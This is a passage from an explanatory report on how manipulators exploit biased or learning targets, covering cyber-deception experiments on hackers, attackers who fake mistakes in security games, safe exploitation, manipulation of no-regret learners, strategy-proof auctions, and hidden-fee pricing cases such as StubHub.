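The program also failed to influence about 44 percent of players, who attacked at least 95 percent of the time although it sent them almost only true warnings. Nearly 23 percent of this group said they had ignored the warnings. Attacking despite true warnings was now a mistake, since on computer 6 these players would earn 1.4 points per turn, while someone who obeyed would earn 3.2. The defender could not benefit from this mistake because the players still stole whenever nobody was watching. Cranford and colleagues suggest moving the analysts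 towards the computers such players prefer.

They also designed a scheme that sometimes stays silent when an analyst is watching. If no analyst is watching the computer, the scheme shows the message less likely to lead to an attack. If an analyst is watching, it shows the message more likely to lead to one, so that the player gets caught and becomes more cautious. In simulations, this reduced attacks by an average of only 2.7 percent.

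### Skilled hackers on a simulated network

Online workers playing for a few dollars may behave differently from hackers. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) traces the study of attackers' biases to the 2019 Tularosa experiment, in which researchers observed participants attacking a network. That experiment helped inspire ReSCIND, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme aims to make attackers less effective by influencing their decisions, according to IARPA's *ReSCIND*. Washington Technology's *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology* (2024) reported the start of its research contracts.

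One of its projects, GAMBiT, had participants attack a copy of a small company's network with 38 machines, 13 of which formed a route to the most valuable data. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. All participants had passed a test of hacking skill, and they spent two eight-hour days trying to break in and steal files. Nineteen people attacked a network with triggers, which are planted files, accounts or settings intended to provoke a particular bias. Twenty then attacked the same network without triggers, and 22 attacked one with improved triggers. A companion paper on the data, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), reports 20 people in the last group.

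The triggers appeared to slow people down. Participants without them got further into the network, although the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.0495) and most people never passed the second of 12 levels. The clearest difference was that the group without triggers aimed 67.8 percent of its commands at machines on the useful route, compared with 49.5 percent for the group with improved triggers (*p* = 0.003). People with triggers also set off more security alerts on one important machine.

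The evidence for individual triggers is more mixed. Among the five that participants encountered most often, the results were:

| Trigger | Intended bias | Interacted, out of those who encountered it | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note containing a tempting login | Loss aversion | 12 of 17 | More activity on the machine holding the note, and more alerts |
| Accounts that only seemed to have administrator powers | Base-rate neglect | 9 of 13 | No significant change in use of administrator accounts |
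| Altered command that closed the attacker's session | Confirmation bias and sunk cost | 8 of 14 | No clear increase in attempts to log back in |
| Password-protected decoy file | Sunk cost | 10 of 18 | Fewer alerts |
| Files with eye-catching names | Availability bias | 6 of 10 | More signs of downloading, but little time spent |

The sunk-cost fallacy means persisting because of effort already spent, and availability bias means giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Participants spent longest on the note and the fake administrator accounts, but there is no equivalent time for the group without triggers. Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers' effects are hard to separate because several sat on the same machine. They also ran the groups at different times.

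### Bias or good bait?

A trigger may work for reasons other than the bias it was meant to exploit. The tempting note offered a quick but risky login and mentioned a slower, more reliable way in. Beltz and colleagues reasoned that loss-averse attackers would take the risk to avoid losing time. Yet their bias-detection software relies on the opposite assumption, that loss-averse attackers prefer actions with less risk of discovery. An attacker with no bias might also try a login that could save hours of work. A third group, given equally attractive decoys that weren't designed to exploit a bias, would have helped to separate bias from ordinary curiosity.

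The fake administrator accounts have a similar problem. They belonged to a group that normally has administrator powers, but a hidden setting removed those powers. Assuming that the accounts had the group's usual powers looks more like relying on a base rate than neglecting one. The attacker's real disadvantage was not knowing about the setting, a capability gap that a quick check would have closed.

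Other work in the programme offers some support for the general idea. Beltz and colleagues cite a ReSCIND study of 111 cyber experts in which 81 percent of the biases it examined from the traditional literature also appeared in cyber tasks. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists two experiments by the contractor Charles River Analytics, each with 34 participants. One threatened hackers with the loss of resources, and the other used out-of-place weaknesses to test base-rate neglect. In an assessment of its own work, Charles River Analytics reports that its most effective studies were those of loss aversion and of judging by resemblance, the broader habit behind base-rate neglect. GAMBiT's researchers have also studied people's dislike of unknown odds, in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025).

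### Attackers who misread the defender

Attackers also have to judge the people defending a network. *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception* (Shinde and Doshi, 2024) models an attacker who may be on either a critical machine or a honeypot, facing a defender who may be active or passive. An active defender fights back on a critical machine but at first does nothing on a honeypot, hoping to study the intruder. A passive defender never acts.

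Suppose the attacker initially thinks all four combinations are equally likely and sees no reaction. An attacker who can tell that the machine is a honeypot learns nothing about the defender, because both types would stay quiet there, so the belief that the defender is passive stays at 50 percent. An attacker who doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of machine reasons that an active defender stays quiet half the time and a passive one always does, so that belief rises to 67 percent. This is the fundamental attribution error, with the same explanation as in the example of the naive judge of eye contact.

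Confirmation bias then slows the correction. Shinde and Doshi raise the likelihood of each observation to a power of

1 / (1 + distance between the observation and what the attacker expected).

More surprising evidence gets a smaller power, so it counts for less. In their example, an attacker who thinks the defender is probably passive sees the defender plant decoy files. Bayes' rule would raise the attacker's belief in an active defender from 33 to 74 percent, but the biased attacker reaches only 60 percent. Grether's rule gives the same answer when *a* is about 0.64. Unlike the weighted average Yang and Zhu use, this rule need not slow an attacker's response to evidence that fits what they already believe.

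Shinde and Doshi simulated 100 attacks on a honeypot by each type of attacker. The rational attacker stayed for 2.37 steps on average, and the one with both biases stayed for 6.26. The defender saw an average of 1.19 different kinds of action from the rational attacker and 4 from the biased one. But much of this difference comes from what the attackers know. The rational attacker could recognise a honeypot and leave, while the biased one had no separate concept of a honeypot and expected a reward for altering its data. An attacker who learned that honeypots exist might avoid much of the deception, even with both biases. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how common attackers like the biased one are.

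### Making mistakes on purpose

A defender who learns from past attacks assumes that the attackers behaved naturally. An attacker can exploit this by making deliberate mistakes, so that the defender learns a false model and prepares the wrong defence. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, studies this deception for quantal response, building on a model that Thanh Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020.

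In this game, most attackers choose with the same precision λ, which the defender does not know. One attacker is perfectly rational and carries out a fixed share of the attacks. The defender cannot tell the attackers apart, so it estimates a single λ from the whole record of attacks and designs the best defence against an attacker with that precision.

The owner of the two shops faces the same problem. Unless the guard is there, a burglary at shop A is worth 1 to the burglar and costs the owner 10, while one at shop B is worth 3 and costs 2. Suppose the guard splits the first few months evenly between the shops, so that an attempt is worth 0.5 on average at A and 1.5 at B. Ordinary burglars make 76 attempts at B and 4 at A, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.9. A rational burglar makes another 20 attempts.

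| Rational burglar's 20 attempts | Owner's estimate of λ | Guard's nights at A afterwards | Burglar's average gain at B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at B, the better choice | 3.2 | 51% | 1.5 |
| All at A, to seem careless | 1.2 | 70% | 2.1 |

The burglar's apparent carelessness draws the guard to A, where the owner has most to lose, so B is left open more often. The burglar loses 1 per attempt by pretending, or 20 in all, and needs about 35 more attempts to recover the loss. Butler and colleagues' attacker considers only the later gain, so faking looks more attractive than it would to someone who also counted the earlier loss.

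### Seeing through the act

The owner can undo the deception by working out what a rational burglar would have faked. The owner has recorded 24 attempts at A and 76 at B. If any 20 of these 100 attempts might be fake, the ordinary burglars' λ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.9. But a burglar who wanted the guard at A would have made all 20 fake attempts there. The owner therefore removes 20 attempts at A, gets a λ of 2.9, and goes back to guarding A on about half of nights.

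The defender can't always recover the exact value of λ, because the rational attacker may produce the same preferred false λ from several true ones. The defender then learns only a range. Butler and colleagues find each end of the range by binary search. They guess a true λ, calculate the false estimate the rational attacker would produce from it, and adjust the guess until that estimate matches the defender's. When there are few recorded attacks, they repeat the search for many random samples and keep a range wide enough to cover all the answers. The defender then chooses the plan that does best against the most harmful λ in the range, while also allowing for the rational attacker.

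In simulated games with 250 ordinary attacks each, this correction significantly improved the defender's results. Without it, the defender did much worse as the faker's share of attacks grew. When the defender used the correction, the faker's payoff fell as its share grew, because the defender knew that share and planned more for a rational opponent.

Real defenders rarely know how many of their records are fake, or exactly what each attack is worth to the attacker. The correction also assumes that the faker expects the defender to suspect nothing. Butler and colleagues justify this assumption with evidence that people usually reason only a few steps ahead, but a faker who anticipated the correction might choose different fakes.

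Faking a bias can require much less sacrifice than in the burglar's case. In the Carnegie Mellon game, a player loses nothing on average by attacking after a warning while some warnings are false. The adaptive program responds to frequent attackers with blocks of true warnings. On computer 6, these blocks are worth 3.2 points per turn to a player who obeys the warnings, compared with 1.4 in a deceptive block. A rational player who recognised the blocks could therefore keep attacking during the deceptive ones to bring on the true warnings, then obey those to collect the higher reward. Obeying would eventually bring the false warnings back, and the player could start again. None of the experiments tested this strategy.

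GAMBiT's bias-detecting software would also be easy to mislead. It counts giving up on a method after a failure as a sign of base-rate neglect, and may count repeating the failed method as a sign of confirmation bias. An intruder who knew these rules could choose which bias to display. Because the software's scores for five biases add up to 100 percent, even an attacker with none of them would appear to have at least one.

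### Would automated attackers share these biases?

All these experiments used people, or simulations meant to resemble them, so any conclusion about automated attackers is an inference. Some human weaknesses seem unlikely to carry over. Beltz and colleagues suggest that tiredness, frustration and time pressure may make hackers more biased over a long attack, and one of their participants did interact with more triggers towards the end, but a program does not get tired. It can also keep an exact record of which warnings were false, although even then it would have no reason to withdraw in the Carnegie Mellon game.

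Other weaknesses are not specific to humans. The simulated player became overconfident because it stored its expectations alongside real results. An automated attacker could become overconfident in the same way if it recorded its predictions of what would work and later treated them as evidence. A honeypot can also fool an unbiased attacker, human or automated, that has no way to recognise it.

Language models may also have their own biases or share some of ours. Foster's six models, for example, shared people's bias towards a big prize. But tactics that work on people may fail on a program, as Dezfouli and colleagues found with a simple learning algorithm. A defender would therefore have to test its triggers on the kind of program it expected to face. With a copy of that program, it could run thousands of trials, which is impossible with human hackers. The attacker could run the same trials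 against a copy of the defence and program its own software to make convincing mistakes.

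## Which strategies and rules limit what any manipulator can gain?

A defender who prepares for one particular bias may have picked the wrong one, and an opponent can fake a bias, as the rational burglar did. The alternative is to choose a strategy or a set of rules that holds up whichever weakness the manipulator tries to use. Let *G*(*d*, *b*, *m*) be the exploitation gain when the designer chooses *d*, the target has bias *b* and the manipulator plays *m*. The designer looks for the *d* with the smallest worst case:

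minimise over *d* [maximum over *b* and *m* of *G*(*d*, *b*, *m*)]

On its own, this problem has a useless solution, which is to stop anyone from playing. No fraudster can rob a person who answers no messages, but in the earlier example that person gives up $4,230 per 100 messages. So the designer must also set a minimum for what the players get from the game.

### Playing safe alone

In a two-player zero-sum game, the target can solve the problem without a designer's help. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the target's average payoff when the target plays *x* and the manipulator plays *y*. The minimax theorem, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, credit to John von Neumann, states that

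max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the most the target can guarantee itself, and the right side is the least to which a manipulator can hold a target who makes no mistakes. Because the two are equal, a target who plays an equilibrium strategy gives a manipulator nothing extra and doesn't need to know the manipulator's plan. Alon and colleagues' player fell back on the same kind of strategy after failing to identify its opponent.

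Finding the equilibrium can be hard. Two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. Poker programs solve a simplified version and translate the answer back to the full game, which leaves small weaknesses in their strategy.

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not be the safest one. In the lopsided matching-pennies game with the $80 prize, Row's equilibrium strategy is to play Top half the time, which earns $15 on average if Column always plays Right. Playing Top one time in eight earns Row an average of $18.75 whatever Column does. But this cautious strategy earns much less than Row could get against a harmless opponent. If Column always plays Left, Row could earn $80 every round by always playing Top. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the player assumes that the opponent plays the most harmful strategy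 with some chosen probability and a best response otherwise.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Equilibrium play gives up gains against weak opponents in zero-sum games too. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can sometimes pursue those gains and still secure the value of the game, which they had earlier conjectured to be impossible.

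Their method depends on gifts. An opponent makes a gift by playing something that loses money against one of the player's equilibrium strategies. In the simplest version that Jeary and Turrini describe, the player keeps an account, *k*, of the gifts received so far:

1. The account starts at 0.
2. Before each round, the player works out the best response to their model of the opponent, and how far below the value of the game it could fall if the model is wrong.
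3. If that possible loss is no more than *k*, the player uses the best response. Otherwise, the player uses an equilibrium strategy.
4. After the round, the player adds to *k* the average payoff of the chosen strategy against the opponent's actual move, minus the value of the game.

The account can never fall below zero, so on average the player earns at least the value of the game over the whole match.

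Suppose we add a third option to matching pennies that lets the target pass and give the manipulator 0.5. Passing is a mistake, because the target could lose nothing on average by mixing heads and tails evenly. If the manipulator mixes evenly and the target passes twice, the manipulator gains 1, which is exactly what it could lose by showing heads for certain in the next round. If the target shows tails in that round, the manipulator's total gain falls back to zero and it returns to mixing. If the target shows heads, the total rises to 2.

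Ordinary matching pennies offers no such chance, because mixing evenly earns 0 on average against anyone. The account stays at zero, and the player can never favour heads or tails without risking an average loss. Li and colleagues quantify the dilemma. Suppose a manipulator believes that the target always shows heads, and therefore plays heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. If the belief is right, the manipulator earns λ, which is 1 − λ less than the best response. If the target always shows tails instead, the manipulator earns −λ, which is 1 + λ less than the best response. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for every λ, and Li and colleagues prove that no strategy improves on this trade-off.

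Safe exploitation also partly protects the player against faked weaknesses. An opponent who wants to lure the player into a trap must first take real losses, and the trap can win back no more than those losses.

For games too large to solve, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy, so the guarantee is only as good as that strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) adds a safety budget, ρ, which the player chooses. The player may then use any strategy whose worst-case payoff is at most ρ below that of the starting strategy, including strategies meant only to find out how the opponent plays.

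### How a manipulator milks a learner

Many players neither compute an equilibrium nor model their opponent. They try things and do more of whatever has worked, and so do many of the programs that set prices and place bids for them. Computer scientists judge such a learner by its regret:

regret = total payoff of the best single action − the learner's actual total

A learner's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round, with the other side's moves unchanged, and what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does. Such a learner has to randomise, as a player of matching pennies does, because an opponent who could predict its moves could exploit them.

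A standard method is exponential weights, which favours actions that would have earned more so far. With *k* actions, *n* rounds and payoffs with a range of *h*, its average regret is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*), as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. For three actions, a range of 2 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.04 per round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that in zero-sum games a manipulator can't average more than the value of the game against a no-regret learner in the long run. They also proved that in other games, if the learner has only two actions, the manipulator can't average more than its Stackelberg payoff, which is the most it could earn as leader against a target that makes no mistakes.

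The protection can fail when there are three actions. This is their example, with 0.1 in place of an arbitrarily small number and the manipulator's payoff listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Manipulator plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator's Stackelberg payoff is 0. It wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the manipulator loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 even when the learner plays Right.

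A manipulator who changes its play partway through can do much better. In this example, it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total that each of the learner's actions would have earned by the end of each stage. For simplicity, the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Manipulator plays | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner plays | Manipulator earns |
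|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

The manipulator averages 0.9 per round. Middle is the learner's best action in every round of the second half, but its total payoff falls so far behind in the first 500 rounds that it catches up only at the very end. Exponential weights and similar methods shift more gradually between actions, but in a long game the result is nearly the same.

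The learner finishes with a total of 0. No single action would have earned more, so its regret is also 0. A learner can therefore meet the usual regret standard perfectly and still let the manipulator gain a lot.

### A separate record for each action

Swap regret is a stricter standard. For each action, it counts only the rounds in which the learner chose that action, and compares the result with the best replacement for those rounds:

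swap regret = sum over actions *b* of (best total from one replacement in the rounds when the learner played *b* − the learner's total in those rounds)

In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds. Middle would have earned 450 in those rounds and Right earned 0, so the swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round. A longer version of the game would not reduce this average.

Deng and colleagues proved that a learner with no swap regret holds the manipulator to its Stackelberg payoff in the long run. If the manipulator had played Bottom in more than half of the rounds in which the learner played Right, the learner would have done better playing Middle in those rounds, and so would have swap regret. The manipulator therefore played Bottom in at most about half of them and averaged no more than about 0. The same argument works for every action in any such game. In the rounds when the learner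 plays *b*, *b* is a best response, or very nearly one, to the manipulator's mix of moves. By definition, no such mix earns the manipulator more than its Stackelberg payoff.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from ordinary ones. Their method assigns each action a separate ordinary learner, which learns what would work better in the rounds when that action is played. In the example, the record for Right begins only when the learner first switches to Right. As Hartline points out, Middle then looks attractive immediately, and the manipulator starts to lose 2 per round.

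*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If a learner doesn't keep its swap regret low, there is some game in which a manipulator can beat its own Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) proves that some other algorithm does at least as well as exponential weights against every possible opponent in the long run, and strictly better against some.

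### What the guarantee leaves open

A manipulator held to its Stackelberg payoff can still gain a lot. The tax office and the prosecutor both owed their advantage to commitment, and a learner with no swap regret does not remove that advantage. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a manipulator can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner. It may even get there sooner if the learner has no swap regret. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that the number of rounds a manipulator needs grows only moderately with the number of actions against such a learner, but exponentially against some ordinary no-regret learners.

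The cap can also take a long time to limit the manipulator's gains. Hartline gives a game in which a mistake hurts the learner very little and benefits the manipulator a lot. Suppose each mistake costs the learner one cent and earns the manipulator a dollar. A learner whose swap regret has fallen to half a cent per round may still make the mistake half the time, which earns the manipulator an average of 50 cents per round.

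In games with private information or several moves in a row, such as auctions and poker, there are many competing definitions of swap regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduced one, profile swap regret, in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They proved that a learner is safe from manipulation in these games exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They also designed the first efficient algorithms with this guarantee, although measuring how much profile swap regret a learner has built up in a given match can be very hard.

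Having several learners creates another gap in protection. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows far more than they do. In their counterexample, two learners each try to match the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, while the manipulator earns 1 whenever the learners disagree. If the manipulator alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to an even mix and, because they randomise separately, disagree about half the time. If the manipulator instead draws from a fixed random mix, chance streaks push both learners towards the same choice, so they agree more often. The manipulator therefore earns more by adapting than by using a fixed mix, even though neither learner has any swap regret in the long run. The gain guaranteed by the proof is only about 0.00001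 per round, but it never disappears.

Collina and colleagues also give algorithms that close this gap without making the sellers share secret random numbers, which competitors may be unwilling or forbidden to share. But the algorithms must compute an equilibrium among the learners in every round. The researchers proved that no fast method can avoid this computation in general, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is in fact easy.

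Users can also have an incentive to mislead their own learning programs. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms whose programs decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and both firms pay 1/2 per unit to produce.

| Costs the firms report to their programs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth (1/2) | 1/36 | 1/36 |
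| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 tells the truth | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm 1's false report makes its program produce too much, and firm 2's program learns to produce less in response. When both firms report falsely, both earn less than if they had told the truth, though their customers pay less.

### Rules that make the best choice obvious

The protections so far depend on the target following a good strategy, but a designer can instead write rules that make a good strategy easy to see. In a strategy-proof mechanism, acting on one's true preferences is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The usual example is the sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at $10 should bid $10. Bidding $12 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and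 $12, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them.

People often fail to see this. In laboratory experiments going back to the 1980s, they regularly bid too much in second-price auctions. A seller who expects the $12 bid can exploit it by having an accomplice bid $11.90, so that the winner loses $1.90.

Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) identifies rules that require less reasoning from participants. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first moment at which it differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy. Li shows that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the dominant strategies that a person with a certain kind of limited reasoning can recognise.

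The sealed auction fails this test because the best outcome of bidding $12 is winning for almost nothing, while the worst outcome of bidding $10 is losing the auction. To see that $10 is the better bid, the bidder has to go through the rivals' possible bids one by one. An ascending auction passes the test. The price rises on a clock until one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. When the clock shows $8, quitting earns 0, while staying until $10 earns at least 0. Once the price passes $10, staying can't earn anything and quitting loses nothing.

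Both auctions should give the same result, yet in Li's experiment people stuck to the dominant strategy more closely in the ascending one. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated the experiment with three intermediate formats to separate the effects of seeing a rising clock after bidding, bidding live against the clock, and learning when rivals drop out. Li's theory attributes the improvement to live bidding, but that step alone had no significant effect, so the clock and the information about rivals must account for most of the improvement. The ascending auction still looks like the better design, but obviousness in Li's sense may not be the reason.

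The auctioneer may be the manipulator. In a sealed second-price auction, an auctioneer who holds bids of $10 and $6 can charge the winner $9.99 by claiming that was the second bid. In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) look for auctions that the auctioneer has no reason to rig when each bidder sees only their own dealings with the auctioneer. Among the revenue-maximising auctions they study, in which only winners pay, the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one that meets this standard. In an ascending auction, an auctioneer who invents a rival to keep the price rising risks driving away the only real bidder left.

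### Designing for players who reason only a few steps

A dominant strategy also works when players reason to different depths. Level-1 and level-2 players expect different things of other people, but a dominant strategy is a best response to any expectation. Everyone from level 1 upwards should therefore choose it, and the designer doesn't need to know how many steps of reasoning each player takes. Only level-0 players, who choose at random, remain unprotected.

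Suppose a buyer values an item at somewhere between $0 and $100, the seller's lowest acceptable price lies in the same range, and all amounts are equally likely. Under a split-the-difference rule, the buyer names a bid and the seller names an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer has a reason to bid below their true value, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than their lowest acceptable price. How far each goes depends on what they expect from the other. A level-1 buyer assumes the asking price is random and bids two-thirds of their true value. If the seller reasons the same way, they trade only when the item is worth at least $50 more to the buyer than to the seller. In the best-known equilibrium, a difference of $25 is enough.

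The alternative is a fixed price of $50, which each side can only accept or refuse. Each side does best by accepting if the price suits it, whatever the other side does. The table shows how much of the total possible benefit from trade each rule achieves.

| How the players reason | Split the difference | Fixed price of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Level 2 | about 92% | 75% |
| Equilibrium | 84% | 75% |

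A designer who knew that the players took two steps of reasoning, or that they would reach the equilibrium, would let them split the difference. Without that knowledge, the designer would choose the fixed price, because its worst result in the table is 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for splitting the difference. The fixed price also removes any reward for reasoning more deeply than the other side, because a player's best answer doesn't depend on how the other side thinks.

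### The price of a guarantee

The fixed price wastes a quarter of the possible benefit, and obviously strategy-proof mechanisms cannot achieve some goals at all. For example, a match between doctors and hospitals is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Economists have proved that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always produces a stable match.

A designer also has to persuade people that the rules are what they seem, because announcing that honesty is the best strategy may achieve little if people can't check it. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* mentions that Google's advertising material appeared to imply that its ad auction was strategy-proof, when it wasn't. Even a rule that makes honesty the best strategy for people may not do so when programs act for them. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that when learning programs bid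 repeatedly in second-price auctions, their users gain by misreporting what the items are worth to them.

The guarantees for learners are the hardest to carry over to people. They describe averages over very long games, while a pensioner may lose a lifetime's savings on the first scam call. They also require careful randomising and a separate record for every action. Hartline cites a 2017 study by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti in which a low-regret model predicted people's behaviour in several experiments better than classical models. But the model assumes the ordinary kind of low regret, which the manipulator in the three-action game exploited to gain 0.9 per round.

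## Do disclosure, training, attention aids and legal bans protect people?

Few people can randomise carefully or keep a separate record for every action, so regulators and employers usually try simpler protections. Disclosure gives the target information that a manipulator would rather hide. Training is meant to improve the target's judgement, and attention aids change what the target notices. A legal ban takes some strategies away from the manipulator or makes them less worthwhile.

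### Why competition may not expose hidden fees

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a company that hides its fees may not lose customers to an honest rival that reveals them. In the paper's example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and the hotel can charge a guest up to $20 more for extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost it nothing. Naive guests don't think about extras when they book. Informed guests expect the high charges and avoid them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car, which causes them $10 worth of inconvenience.

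If all guests are naive, competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80, because the hotel earns the other $20 from extras. A rival could offer rooms at $100 with free extras and warn everyone about the first hotel's charges. But guests who understand the warning would still prefer the first hotel, where they can pay $80 and avoid the extras with $10 of inconvenience. The warning saves these guests money but gains the rival no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

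Let α be the share of naive guests, *f* the highest possible charge for extras and *e* the cost of avoiding them. Under strong competition, hotels that hide the charge set

room price = cost of the room − α*f*.

An informed guest at such a hotel bears this price plus *e*, while an honest rival charges the full cost of the room. The informed guest therefore stays if α*f* > *e*, or equivalently α > *e*/*f*. In the example, hidden charges persist if more than half of guests are naive.

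| Share of naive guests | Room price | Charge for extras | Naive guest's total cost | Informed guest's total cost | Average inconvenience per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20, hidden | $100 | – | $0 |
| 80% | $84 | $20, hidden | $104 | $94 | $2 |
| 60% | $88 | $20, hidden | $108 | $98 | $4 |
| 40% | $90 | $10, advertised | $100 | $100 | $0 |

An education campaign that reduced the naive share from 80 to 60 percent would help the people it reached, but it would cost each remaining naive guest another $4 and double the average inconvenience. Only a campaign that brought the share below half would end the hidden charges.

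The hotels make the same profit in every row, so their exploitation gain is zero by the measure used so far, but naive guests still lose. When 80 percent of guests are naive, their losses average $3.20 across all guests. Of this, $1.20 subsidises the informed guests' rooms, and the other $2 is the inconvenience informed guests go through to avoid the extras. A regulator who looked only for unusually high profits would miss these losses.

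Gabaix and Laibson expect customers to learn about any particular fee over time, and they cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, and companies invent new fees. They are also cautious about disclosure rules. A printer maker could advertise the cost of ink per page, which only 3 percent of buyers in one survey said they knew. But no single number sums up the many different fees on a bank account.

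### Moving the fees on StubHub

Buyers can't avoid mandatory ticket fees the way they can avoid hotel extras, so those who know about the fees gain nothing from a seller who hides them. But a seller who shows the full price looks more expensive to anyone who compares advertised prices.

In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on the ticket resale site StubHub in August 2015. The site randomly divided several million US visitors into two groups. One saw full prices from the start, while the other saw the fees, about 15 percent of the ticket price, only at checkout.

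Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21 percent more than those who saw them early, so early disclosure reduced spending by about 17 percent. Late fees made people 14 percent more likely to buy, and those who bought spent about 5 percent more because they chose better seats. For example, someone who wants to spend $100 in total should pick a ticket listed at about $87, but if the fees are hidden, they may pick one listed at $100 and pay $115.

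Visitors who saw the fees late were 19 percent more likely to select a ticket than those who knew the full price from the start. At checkout they were 45 percent less likely to complete the purchase, but enough of them did to raise total sales. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper.

Showing fees late in the purchase raised spending by 15 percent even among people who had visited the site at least ten times before. This suggests that buyers were not simply unaware of the fees, since one purchase should have taught them. After the experiment, StubHub hid the fees from everyone until late in the purchase. Buyers who had already encountered late-disclosed fees then spent about as much as buyers seeing them for the first time. Knowing that a fee is coming may not help much if the buyer has to work it out for every ticket.

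These results may not carry over to other markets. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers in which a German cinema hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy, but more gave up when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. The StubHub experiment measured spending, not satisfaction, so we can't tell from it how many of the extra buyers regretted their purchase. Buyers who were shown the fees late were slightly more likely to return to the site over the next year.

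### Laws against hidden fees

StubHub began showing full prices voluntarily in 2014. It stopped in August 2015 because the practice put it at a disadvantage against competitors who hid their fees, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). A rule that binds every seller removes this disadvantage. Since 12 May 2025, a US rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, including all mandatory fees, wherever they show any price.

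The rule also temporarily rewarded sellers for being the last to comply. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleges in its complaint that StubHub planned to delay compliance through the release of the National Football League's schedule, one of StubHub's busiest times. In one example, a ticket advertised at $236 carried another $59 in fees. In a June 2025 document, StubHub wrote "Lowest lead-in price wins" to explain why its sales had risen at first, after competitors switched to full prices before it did.

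StubHub agreed to pay $10 million for customer refunds, according to the FTC. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. A spokesperson quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing* disagreed with the FTC's view and said the case covered only three days.

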